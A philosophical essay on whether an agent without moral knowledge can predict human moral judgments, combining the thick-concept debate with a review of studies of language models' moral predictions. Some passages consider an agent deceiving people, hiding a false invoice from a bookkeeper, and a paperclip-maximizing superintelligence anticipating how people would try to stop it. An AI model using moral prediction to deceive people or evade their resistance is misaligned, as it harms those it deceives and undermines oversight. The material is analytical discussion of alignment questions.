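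McDowell's targets were Hare and Mackie. He took both of them to think that valuing something consists of noticing a neutral feature of the world and having an attitude towards it. He asked his readers to imagine a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who tries to learn the word for it. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* both lay out the argument in numbered premises. Adapted to cruelty, it goes roughly like this:

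1. If the concept of cruelty consists of a non-moral description plus disapproval, then some non-moral description fits all and only the cruel acts.
2. An outsider could then learn this description and use it to predict which new acts people would call cruel, without trying to understand what they have against cruelty.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. So the concept of cruelty does not consist of a non-moral description plus disapproval.

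Examples provide most of the support for the third step. Margaret Little points out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not. "Causing pain" is therefore too broad a description of cruelty. "Causing unnecessary pain" is more accurate, but only because "unnecessary" depends on which pains are worth causing. Little concludes that we can't say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

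*Shapelessness* is the claim that the things a moral concept applies to have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms. It would explain why the outsider fails, because he would be looking for a common feature that isn't there. McDowell noted that shapelessness is compatible with supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. Supervenience implies that a cruel joke differs from a harmless one in some non-moral way, but not that all cruel jokes resemble each other.

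McDowell did not claim to have proved that moral concepts are shapeless, and Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, says that nobody has a knockdown argument either way. The outsider's failure is only the expected result of a thought experiment, and Hare expected a different result. He imagined being a "hard-bitten" man who can recognize the qualities that people call kind but doesn't esteem them. He said such a man would have no difficulty predicting that people will also call someone with slightly different qualities kind.

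Blomberg objects that Hare assumes kind people share some descriptive qualities from which to extrapolate, which McDowell denies. He also thinks the burden of proof is on Hare, who has to find a matching description for every thick concept, whereas McDowell needs only one concept that has none. This seems right about their dispute, but premise 2 requires less than Hare claimed, because the hard-bitten man doesn't need a description if he gets the new cases right. It would also be circular for a critic of premise 2 to cite the outsider's failure as evidence of shapelessness and then use shapelessness to show that the outsider would fail.

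### Williams's observer

McDowell's outsider tries to predict what people will admire without trying to understand why they admire it. A pure predictor would not be restricted in this way. Williams thought that an insightful observer could anticipate how people will use a thick concept without sharing their values, but would have to "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point".

The anthropologist among the mourning villagers is an observer of this kind. If she thinks they avoid the dead man's name to spare his widow, she will predict that nobody minds if a shepherd says it alone on a hillside. But if they are really afraid of calling him back, they will mind a great deal. She can't reliably predict their reaction until she knows the point of the rule, but she doesn't have to believe that dead men come back.

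Williams's remark doesn't settle whether the outsider needs sympathy to enter the villagers' outlook. She might do this by feeling a little of their dread when she hears the name, and noticing what sets it off. People probably often understand each other this way, and an agent that felt nothing could not. But she might instead work out what someone with that fear would object to, much as Boyd thought a con artist with a good theory of psychology might do. If feeling is necessary, an agent without it would be bad at predicting moral judgments as well as at knowing moral facts, and premise 2 would be false of any machine that feels nothing.

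Blomberg complains that philosophers who follow McDowell and Williams have not explained how imaginatively grasping a concept's point differs from accepting the values behind it. The anthropologist's knowledge of what the villagers fear would be one answer. But it is unlikely to satisfy McDowell's defenders, because it treats imaginative understanding as ordinary psychological knowledge, which a pure predictor could have.

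The outsider doesn't seem to need moral knowledge. Roberts discusses Simon Blackburn's example of people who say "fat" with a sneer. They might not call Pavarotti fat in this way, despite his size, because they admire him too much. An outsider who knew only what everyone weighed would wrongly expect them to sneer at him. To predict how they use the word, the outsider has to know whom they admire, but not who deserves the sneer, since presumably nobody does.

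Someone who sells flour in both the hill town and the port can likewise learn what people in each will say about a broken promise. He can't accept both outlooks, so his ability to predict what people will say can't come from accepting their outlook.

A defender of McDowell could reply that people are often right about cruelty, and that seeing what they see in a cruel act is then a way of knowing a moral fact. An agent that learned to predict their judgments well would no longer be a pure predictor. Premise 2 would be strictly false, but this might never put a capable agent at a disadvantage, because it would acquire the moral knowledge while learning to predict.

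### Learning from a limited number of examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that shapeless moral concepts would be impossible to learn. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), a reprint of their paper from 2000, begins with a moral judgment that changes each time we learn another non-moral fact. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we hear that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgment.

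Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith about how we learn concepts. We see a limited number of examples and can then apply the concept to new ones. They think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common, which we have learned to recognize. It may be extremely complicated, and it may be disjunctive. Wittgenstein said that games have no single feature in common and are united only by overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games might still share the feature of having at least one of several properties.

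Suppose that twenty yes-or-no facts about a joke can affect whether it is cruel. These facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways. If the verdicts followed no pattern, a child who had learned the verdicts for a thousand combinations could only guess at the rest. Children do much better than guess, so the verdicts must follow some pattern that a child can pick up.

Jay Garfield objects that creatures with our limitations could learn only a fairly short, clear pattern, and Tsu adds that hardly anyone has tried to state one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that we may know a pattern without being able to state it. Tsu thinks they would then need to explain how we learn it. That is a reasonable request, but their answer is not far-fetched, since English speakers say "a little old wooden box" and never "a wooden old little box", though few of them could give the rule.

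Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, gives a different reply in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepts for the sake of argument that we learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must then be similar in ways that only a believer in moral principles could allow. Blomberg reports that Dancy appeals to neural-network models of the mind, and to theories on which we classify things by comparing them with typical examples, to show that a learner could master a shapeless concept. Marcello Guarini, who modeled the classification of moral cases with simple neural networks, doubts in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* that such networks can support Dancy's argument.

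Dancy's reply may save the claim that moral concepts are shapeless, but it doesn't help anyone use that claim against premise 2. If a neural network can learn to apply a shapeless concept, shapelessness doesn't prevent a machine from predicting moral judgments.

McDowell's defenders could still say that children pick up an evaluative pattern, which they can see only because they share the concerns of the adults around them. This might be true in a way that matters for the pure predictor. A toddler who winces when another child falls over already has a way of grouping scraped knees with pinches and snatched toys, so she may need only a few examples to learn "cruel", while an agent that never winces might need thousands. That would weaken premise 2 without refuting it. But the toddler's advantage would come from her wincing, which started before she knew that anything was wrong.

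### What shapelessness would rule out

According to Roberts, anyone who holds that thick concepts are shapeless has to believe that an outsider could not copy the way people use "tactful", because tactful acts share no non-moral feature to spot. It isn't enough to believe that copying would be very hard. Someone who thinks that tactful acts do share non-moral features could believe that too, if those features were hard to spot without making the evaluations oneself.

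The defender must also be a holist about moral features and accept that what makes one act tactful may make another tactless. Roberts's example is interrupting someone, which is usually impolite but may be tactful if it stops them from making a blunder. And the defender must be a particularist, who denies that any general principle about what tactful acts are like is both true and useful. Particularism still has supporters, such as Sukristiono (2025) in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, but the objection depends on what remains a minority position.

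Roberts finds shapelessness compatible with the claim that two worlds alike in every non-moral way must be alike morally. On her account, two acts with all the same non-moral features might still differ in how tactful they are because of their surroundings, and a defender of shapelessness may have to count the whole world as the surroundings. So even on the strictest version of the view, the non-moral facts taken together may settle whether an act is tactful. She adds that we might lack the non-moral words to describe all of these facts. A lack of words would matter less to an agent that learned from recordings.

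In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen questions whether the evidence for shapelessness is specific to moral concepts. We can't say what all cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel" or relying on our understanding of it, but we have the same trouble with "painful", "red" and "horse". Some biological terms for bodily structures may be similar, since a structure can develop and function normally despite changes in the underlying genes or molecules. If this is right, the difficulty of defining "cruel" doesn't show much about whether an outsider could learn it, because people who have no interest in horses can recognize one without being able to define it.

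Väyrynen adds an argument about context. An old redwood is far older than an old bumblebee, so there is no one age that all old things share. Many moral words also depend on context. A gift that would be generous from a pauper may not be generous from a millionaire. Väyrynen suggests that calling someone selfish in a particular context may mean that they favor their own happiness over other people's by more than some amount. Once the context has fixed that amount, all the selfish acts have something in common that we can describe without using the word "selfish". Some of the apparent shapelessness would then come from lumping together acts that people judge by different standards.

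By observing what people say about the gifts of millionaires and paupers, an agent can learn how much a millionaire has to give before they call him generous. Väyrynen leaves open how contexts fix such standards. Deciding what the standard ought to be may take moral judgment, but the agent only has to find out which standard people use.

Väyrynen also points out that shapelessness concerns which acts really are cruel, and that people can be wrong about this. The pure predictor tries to work out what people will say. Suppose the people of the port mistakenly think that no trick on a foreigner can be cruel. To predict their reactions, it has to expect them to laugh at such tricks. An agent that knew exactly which tricks were cruel, but nothing about the port's opinions, would get these cases wrong. So cruelty itself could be shapeless even if people's judgments about it were quite predictable.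 Tsu mentions experimental work suggesting that people may have no clear moral concepts, only a mixed set of dispositions to make incoherent judgments. Such judgments might be harder to predict, but knowing the moral truth wouldn't help much in predicting them.

The most important distinction for premise 2 is between a definition and a learned function. A definition of cruelty in non-moral words would be a condition D such that, for every act x,

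x is cruel if and only if D(x).

A learned function f takes in a situation s, perhaps as a description or a recording, and returns a verdict f(s). To be useful, it has to match people's verdicts in most new cases, but nobody has to be able to write it down as a sentence. It could consist of millions of numbers in a neural network, none of which corresponds to any word. Shapelessness therefore rules out D but doesn't obviously rule out f, though an agent may still be unable to learn f from the examples available.

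### When is a practical joke cruel?

Suppose the bakers send a new apprentice across town to buy a sack of left-handed flour. The merchant's clerks laugh at him, and when he walks back with nothing, the bakers laugh too and give him a bun. They have deceived him, wasted an hour of his time and laughed at him, but most people would call the joke harmless.

Now suppose that he stammers and is terrified of talking to strangers. People would call the joke cruel if the bakers knew this, but would be more likely to call it unlucky, or perhaps thoughtless, if they didn't. If he has no stammer, but this is the fourth trick they have played on him that month and they have never tricked anyone else, it looks like bullying. If every apprentice for thirty years has had to fetch the flour, it looks more like a welcome.

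The laughter is harder to deal with because its effect varies. It makes the joke seem friendlier when the apprentice joins in, but much worse when the bakers keep laughing while he is close to tears. A checklist that always gave laughter the same weight would get one of these cases wrong. A function can let the effect of the laughter depend on whether the apprentice is laughing, so examples like this, which lead people to holism, are a problem only for checklists.

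To predict the verdicts, a learner would have to track what the apprentice believed and feared, what the bakers knew and wanted, and how they behaved once they saw his reaction. It would also need to know what had happened between them before, and whether he was in a position to answer back. These are mostly facts about people's minds and their history together, which is why descriptions like "causing pain" predict the verdicts so badly.

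Roberts suggests that a defender of shapelessness would count even suffering as an evaluative notion. If so, a list of non-moral facts could not include the apprentice's suffering, and an agent limited to such a list would have a much harder task. But on this view, an agent that could recognize suffering would already know something evaluative, and it is hard to imagine an agent understanding people well without being able to recognize suffering.

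To test the learner, we need a joke unlike the ones it has seen. Suppose the bakers forge a letter telling the apprentice that he has inherited a house, and let him believe it for a weekend. He runs no errand, nobody laughs at him in public, and on Saturday he is delighted. A learner that had noticed only what errand jokes have in common might well expect people to find this one harmless. But most people would think it cruel, especially if he had already told his mother she could live there.

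Another learner might have noticed, from stories about broken engagements or false reports that a missing soldier was alive, how strongly people object when someone deliberately raises another person's hopes and then dashes them. It could predict the verdict on the forged letter by working out how the apprentice would feel on Monday and what other people would think of the bakers for planning the joke. It would not need to decide whether the joke was cruel. Experiments are needed to show how often actual systems get such cases right, and researchers have put many moral cases to language models.

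## How well AI systems predict human moral judgments

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, rate the morality of 464 short descriptions of behavior from psychology experiments, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The match held for people of different ages and genders. GPT-3.5 appeared to have learned from text, without an upbringing, to apply moral words almost exactly as people do.

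### What happened when researchers changed a few words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model had done well because the descriptions resembled text in its training data. They changed a word or two, sometimes only one letter, in each of thirty descriptions so that the meaning was very different. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both sets. One of them, Centaur, was a version of Meta's Llama that its developers had trained further on about ten million responses from psychology experiments to make it answer as human participants do.

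| Original and altered act | People's average rating | Rating by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.9 / 0.5 | −3.9 / −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 / −1.4 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Finding a briefcase and trying to locate its owner / its key | 3.4 / −0.5 | 3.6 / 3.7 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.8 / 1.2 | −4.0 / −1.6 |

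Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original descriptions, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People changed their ratings by 2.2 points on average when the wording changed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its ratings by only 0.4 points and even Centaur by only about 1.25. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize to sentences that look similar, whether or not they mean something similar.

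The high correlation on the original items was also easier to achieve than it sounds, because hardly anyone is neutral about those thirty acts. People's average rating was above 2.3 for sixteen of them and below −1.9 for the other fourteen. A rater that gave 3 to every good deed and −3 to every bad one would correlate with these averages at about 0.99. Familiar phrases may be enough to sort the original acts into these two groups, but in the altered items the same phrases no longer indicated which group an act belonged to.

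The objection has weaknesses. Some of the altered items are very odd, such as the one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed about the altered items more than about the originals, so an average near zero may partly reflect puzzlement. The models were also far weaker than today's. But the item about campaigning to free rightfully convicted people is not odd, and a predictor that misses the difference between rightful and wrongful convictions has made a serious mistake. That mistake is one of reading, though, because someone who knew exactly which prisoners ought to go free would also make it if they read "rightfully" as "wrongfully".

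### A model's own verdict and its forecast of other people's

The models in that experiment rated how ethical each act was and were not asked to predict how ethical other people would find it. These questions can have different answers. For example, a vegetarian may think that eating beef is wrong and know that most of her neighbors disagree. Premise 2 of the no-cost argument, which says that an agent without moral knowledge can predict people's responses, concerns only the prediction. Many studies have instead measured the models' own moral judgments, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about whether better models come closer to people.

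Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the characters' ages, how many there are, and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto put 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations and worked out how much each factor changed a model's choices. This gives nine numbers for each model and nine for people as a whole. Treating each set as a point in nine-dimensional space, he measured the distance D between a model and people. Larger models were closer, roughly according to the power law

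D ∝ S^(−0.10),

where S is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79, which is a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger, since 2^10 is 1,024.

Model size accounted for only about half of the variation in distance from people (measured on a logarithmic scale), and Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of size for the proprietary models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, especially the smaller ones, so size is not the only way to improve. The distance describes a general pattern of preferences, so two models equally far from people could disagree about many particular crashes.

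*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how 21 models and a representative sample of Americans rated the wrongness of 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the human average. They tended to be harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and degrading behavior. Kirgis could not tell which stage of training caused this.

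The two results are compatible, because car crashes and exam cheating may bring out different preferences. Neither shows whether larger models are better or worse at predicting human moral judgments. A company might train a model to give loyalty less weight than most Americans do, and the model could still accurately predict how much weight they give it.

A model's own moral verdicts may be inconsistent. If someone thinks that insulting a friend is worse than breaking a promise, and that breaking a promise is worse than skipping a funeral, she should think the insult is worse than skipping the funeral. Without this property, called transitivity, no ranking from bad to worse can fit her choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by showing five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of moral violations and recording how strongly each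 model leaned towards calling one of them worse. Each model went through twelve sets of pairs, for sixty sets in all. A single ranking fitted the model's leanings in 36 sets, but the model followed that ranking firmly, with a probability of at least 90% for every pair, in only 8.

Wasson and colleagues also presented the same pairs in the opposite order. This changed the model's ranking, or the way it failed to have one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when they averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as people rank them on average. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and might answer more consistently if allowed to. Even so, a researcher who saw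 only the averages would have credited these models with human-like priorities that they did not follow in particular choices.

### Predicting the average verdict

The most direct way to build a predictor is to train it on people's moral judgments. According to Schröder and colleagues, a system called Delphi, trained on crowdsourced judgments, did much better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and could adjust its verdict when the details of a case changed. It also picked up its judges' biases. A predictor has to account for those biases, even though they would be a fault in a moral adviser.

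General-purpose models can also predict average human ratings when asked. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The researchers had 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate these were, from 0 to 9, with about forty ratings per scenario, and asked several models to estimate the averages. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of the participants, even when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers.

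The comparison was somewhat unfair to the participants, who were giving their own opinions. A woman who dislikes public kissing more than her neighbors do would count as inaccurate, even if she knew exactly what they thought. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. This is plausible for belching in an elevator, but less so for serious moral questions, where people often know they are in the minority. A fairer test would have asked people to predict the average too.

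People often predict what others will think of an act from their own opinion of it, and the comparison is still informative about that method. On these scenarios, a model that had learned from text did better than almost anyone would have done that way.

The models' remaining errors tended to go in the same direction, so an agent could not remove them by consulting several models. GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but the actual average was 6.4, perhaps because participants pictured someone reading a hymnal and the model's prediction was based on reading a novel. All four models underestimated the rating for mumbling at the movies, where it may be the most considerate way to talk. These errors seem to come from misunderstanding what people do in churches and cinemas.

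These scenarios mostly concern manners. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested something closer to morality by checking whether models could tell what moral values a piece of writing expresses. It compared three models with nearly 700 human annotators on more than 100,000 social media posts and news extracts. The models usually ranked in the top quarter. On average they missed 19% of the moral content, compared with 53% for the annotators, but they saw moral content that wasn't there somewhat more often (16% against 10%). There was no answer key, so the right answers were estimated statistically from the annotators' own labels. If the estimates are sound, an agent reading the baker's letters would notice more of what she cares about than most people would.

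### Predicting how societies differ

Current models are much worse than the flour merchant's agent at predicting how reactions to the same act, such as a broken promise, differ between communities. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario.

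The models' estimates varied across societies by less than half as much as the actual ratings did. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies was only about 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. They did better on kissing and flirting, possibly because people write more about how cultures differ on these. Asking in the local language helped a little, but even in Arabic, none of the models found the actual differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest, or nearly closest, to their own estimates for the United States.

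Most of the people surveyed were students, so the averages may not represent whole countries. This probably explains little of the failure, because telling GPT-5 to predict students' answers barely improved its estimates.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports results that look better, on weightier topics such as abortion, divorce and bribery. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.50 with the World Values Survey, which covered 55 countries, and at 0.62 with a 39-country Pew Research Center survey. Several older or smaller models had correlations near zero or negative. But these figures pool all the topics and countries, so a model's score rises if it predicts that people almost everywhere disapprove of bribery more than of divorce. Predicting which of two countries disapproves of divorce more is harder,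 and a merchant dealing with both would need that prediction.

Moral knowledge would not have helped much here. Someone who knew for certain whether flirting on a bus is wrong would still have to find out whether Algerians or Saudis mind it more. Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack information about particular societies or have information that the questions did not elicit. Either way, better predictions would require more information about what people in those societies think, or better use of the information the models already have.

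### Predicting how people divide

People in the same town also disagree with each other. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, 2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were wrong. Readers had left 51,776 verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. To make it harder for models to recall the original discussions, the researchers had a model reword each dilemma and dropped those it could still trace to the forum. They then asked a model to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared its share of "acceptable" verdicts with theirs.

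The models' verdicts split in much the same way as people's when people nearly all agreed, but the match got worse as people became more divided. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Two groups of 32 people from the same evenly split population would typically differ by only about 10 points by chance. The models often gave the same answer to a dilemma nearly every time, usually that the behavior was acceptable. They also gave a narrower range of reasons. The ten values that models mentioned most often, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for people's top ten.

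However, Russo and colleagues repeatedly asked for a model's own verdict. Someone who thinks a man was right to skip his brother's wedding will say so all thirty-two times, even if she knows that half the town disagrees. The study shows that repeating the question is a bad way to find out how people divide, but not that a model asked to estimate the split would be equally far off. When the researchers prompted the models with values that people tend to mention on the topic, the match improved by 64%, so at least part of the gap came from how they had asked.

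### Predicting one person's verdict

There is much less evidence about predicting a particular person's judgment of a new case, and it does not favor language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney after seeing twenty of that person's other choices. When the task was to name one of two patients, the examples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 58% to 64% but made almost no difference to two older Gemini models. Simple statistical models fitted to the same twenty examples did substantially better, so the examples contained predictive information that the language models failed to use.

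To predict one person's verdict, an agent also has to know what she suspects about other people's motives, and even recent models differ from people in the motives they attribute. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Their earlier work found that five models ranked the physician's moral character as people did, depending on whether he kept quiet or whom he told. But people thought that a physician who reported his colleague might be acting partly out of self-interest, or even to harm the colleague, while the models attributed the report more to a desire to help others than people did. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, did the same in the new study.

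Wu and Shi also compared people's free answers about a similar story, set in an insurance company, with those of Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Depending on what the employee did, between 8.5% and 16% of people said he wanted to hurt or embarrass his colleagues. Gemma 4 gave such a motive in at most 1% of its answers, but in more than half when the story mentioned a grudge. Some people therefore attributed malice without being given a reason, which the model rarely did. An agent with this habit might correctly predict that the town will approve of a whistleblower but fail to predict the gossip about why he did it.

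### Which forecasts a strategic agent needs

Knowing only customers' average rating of a broken promise does little to help the flour merchant's agent decide whether to break it. Suppose ten customers would rate the broken promise from 0 to 10 for wrongness, and any customer who rates it 8 or more leaves, taking $3,000 in trade. If all ten would rate it 5, nobody leaves and the merchant keeps his $9,000 gain. If five would rate it 9 and the other five 1, the average is still 5, but he loses $15,000 in trade.

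Knowing the average moral judgment is enough for choosing inoffensive words for a public notice or knowing how to behave among strangers. In a boycott or an election, the agent has to know how opinion divides. Keeping a secret usually depends on one person. If a bookkeeper sees a false invoice, the agent has to predict what she will do, even if most bookkeepers would keep quiet, and errors about other people can't offset an error about her. Deception and private bargaining therefore rely most on predictions about individuals, for which the evidence is weakest.

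But these experiments probably understate how well an agent could predict one person's judgments. A model in the kidney study saw twenty choices and could not ask questions. The merchant's agent could read years of the bookkeeper's letters, tell her about a similar case at another firm, and watch how she reacted before it did anything risky. It could also fit a simple statistical model to her past decisions and use that instead of its own guess, and none of these methods requires it to know whether false invoices are wrong.

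The studies give premise 2 good support for average verdicts within a society that is well covered in the models' training data. The systems tested had difficulty predicting divided opinion, the judgments of foreign societies and the judgments of single individuals. None of the studies shows that this difficulty comes from a lack of moral knowledge, because none tests whether an otherwise identical predictor with moral knowledge would do better.

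### Why accuracy does not reveal a pure predictor

A language model that forecasts moral opinion well is not necessarily a pure predictor, meaning one that lacks moral knowledge. Language models learn from text that includes sermons, court rulings and philosophy, as well as opinions about what other people think. If people can acquire moral knowledge from testimony, a model may have acquired some while learning to predict.

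Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 models and found distinct patterns of internal activity for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The patterns separated posts that human readers had labeled with these concerns from posts that they hadn't. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern, the model's moral answers changed in the expected direction, so the patterns help to produce the answers. But a pattern that is active for cruel acts might represent their cruelty or the fact that people call them cruel, and these findings don't settle which, because the two nearly always occur together in the training text.

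A pure predictor and someone who knows the moral facts can score the same on predicting people's moral judgments, even when those judgments are mistaken. Suppose the people of a port will laugh at a cruel trick on a foreigner. A pure predictor will forecast this correctly, and so will a visitor who knows that the trick is cruel and has spent a month in the port.

The simple learners in the kidney study are better candidates for pure predictors than any language model. Each was trained on only twenty of one person's choices, and few people would say it knew who ought to get the kidney. It could still predict that person's other choices, but only when they had the same structure as the first twenty.

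## Whether moral facts help to predict what people will do

An agent that predicted every moral judgment correctly might still fail to predict some of what people do. A tenant who thinks her eviction was fair may drink more, work less, and join a riot. If injustice affects tenants who never notice it, an agent that knew which evictions were unjust could predict behavior that an agent without this knowledge would miss. Premise 3 of the no-cost argument is that moral facts add no predictive information to facts about people's judgments and other non-moral facts, which rules this out.

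A critic of the orthogonality thesis can reject premise 3 and argue that learning to predict people would make a superintelligence safe. Suppose that there are moral truths, that they move anyone who knows them, and that human behavior depends on them so closely that nobody could predict it accurately without knowing them. A superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips would have to predict how people would try to stop it, so it would have to learn the moral truths, and it would then no longer want to harm anyone. An agent that lacked the faculty Bostrom describes would be bad at pursuing any goal that people could obstruct. The argument would not cover goals that nobody noticed until it was too late, or an agent powerful enough to ignore what people did.

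Part of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "morals". To predict people well, we do need to know their morals, in the sense of what they believe to be right. But the critic needs behavior to depend on what is actually right. A courtier who accepted the divine right of kings would kneel whether or not kings had any such right, so we could predict this by knowing only what he accepted. An idea can also come from human behavior without referring to anything real, as the idea of witches did, so the critic can't establish the dependence by pointing out that human behavior gave us the idea of moral truth.

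### The burning cat and the vapor trail

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether moral facts explain anything people think or do. *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline 2015) retells the example from Gilbert Harman that started the dispute. Jane sees Albert pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire for fun, and she immediately thinks he has done something wrong. A physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and immediately thinks a proton has gone by. Harman said that we need the proton to explain what the physicist saw. But to explain Jane's reaction, we seem to need only her moral sensibility and her beliefs about what Albert was doing. She would apparently have reacted the same way whether or not the act was really wrong.

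Nicholas Sturgeon replied with a test, which a handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact should still have held if the assumption had been false. So we should ask whether Jane would have condemned Albert if he had done nothing wrong. By supervenience, Albert's act could have been innocent only if it had differed in some non-moral way. Perhaps he would have been washing the cat with water, and then Jane would not have condemned him. Sturgeon applies the same reasoning to larger events. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly.

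Sturgeon allows that some judgments fail the test. A man who hates children and thinks any child having fun must be up to no good would condemn a group of children whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of their behavior would not explain his opinion even when he happened to be right.

Harman might instead have been asking whether Jane would still condemn Albert for burning the cat if all the non-moral facts were the same but burning cats were not wrong. She surely would. Sturgeon accepts this, but says the same is true of the physicist. She would still think she had observed a proton if her theory were wildly mistaken and vapor trails had nothing to do with protons. He concludes that Harman has found no special problem for ethics.

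That may be a good defense of moral realism, but it is less helpful for forecasting. Sturgeon's version of the question suits a forecaster who doesn't know what Albert did. If she learns that it was wrong, she should expect Jane to be angry. The other version suits a forecaster who watched him do it, and who already expects Jane to be angry. Learning that the act was wrong would not change her forecast. In contrast, a physicist who has seen the trail and then learns that a proton made it can work out which way a magnetic field would bend the particle's path. It is hard to think of anything that someone who watched Albert could work out in this way from learning that his act was wrong.

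Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, argues that Harman and Sturgeon debated the wrong question. Even if moral facts are relevant to explaining what people think, they may not belong in the best explanation. He judges explanations by how many kinds of facts they cover and how few special assumptions they need. He says evolutionary explanations have succeeded in many areas outside ethics, while serious empirical researchers have neglected moral explanations. This neglect is some evidence for premise 3, because people who forecast strikes and elections have strong reasons to use any information that helps, and they do not seem to include injustice as a variable. But they may leave it out because social scientists are trained to avoid moral language, so the evidence is weak.

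### What the word "unjust" can summarize

Moral words can be useful in an explanation even when we know the details. David Brink thought that racial oppression explained the protests in apartheid South Africa better than any list of the laws then in force, because slightly different laws would have led to protests too. Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, compares this to explaining why a glass container cracked. We could describe the motion of every molecule inside, but we would learn more from hearing that the contents were at 100°C, since any other arrangement of molecules at that temperature would also have cracked the glass.

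Information of this kind helps with prediction. Someone who knew the South African laws by heart but had not noticed what they had in common might have expected the protests to stop when the government replaced one law with another.

Sinclair accepts that such explanations are good but denies that they require moral facts. He imagines a man called David, who disapproves of any political arrangement with at least one of three features and expresses his disapproval by calling it "unjust". If we know David's standard, we can infer from his remark that injustice caused a protest that at least one of the three features was present. If any of them would have caused the protest, he has told us something that a description of the one actual feature would leave out. All this could be true even if "unjust" did not refer to any moral property. A pure predictor could use David's remark in the same way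 without disapproving of anything, or invent its own word, such as "brittle", for countries with at least one of the features.

Alexander Miller thinks that moral explanations look good only because we know so little, and that we could do without them if we knew all the details. In a passage that Sinclair quotes, Mark Nelson compares merely useful explanations to the saying "red sky at night, sailor's delight." Sailors who follow the saying may forecast better than sailors with no rule, even though a red sky doesn't calm the sea. Sturgeon objects that Miller's reasoning would also do away with beliefs, desires and DNA, since someone who knew where every particle was wouldn't need to mention them either.

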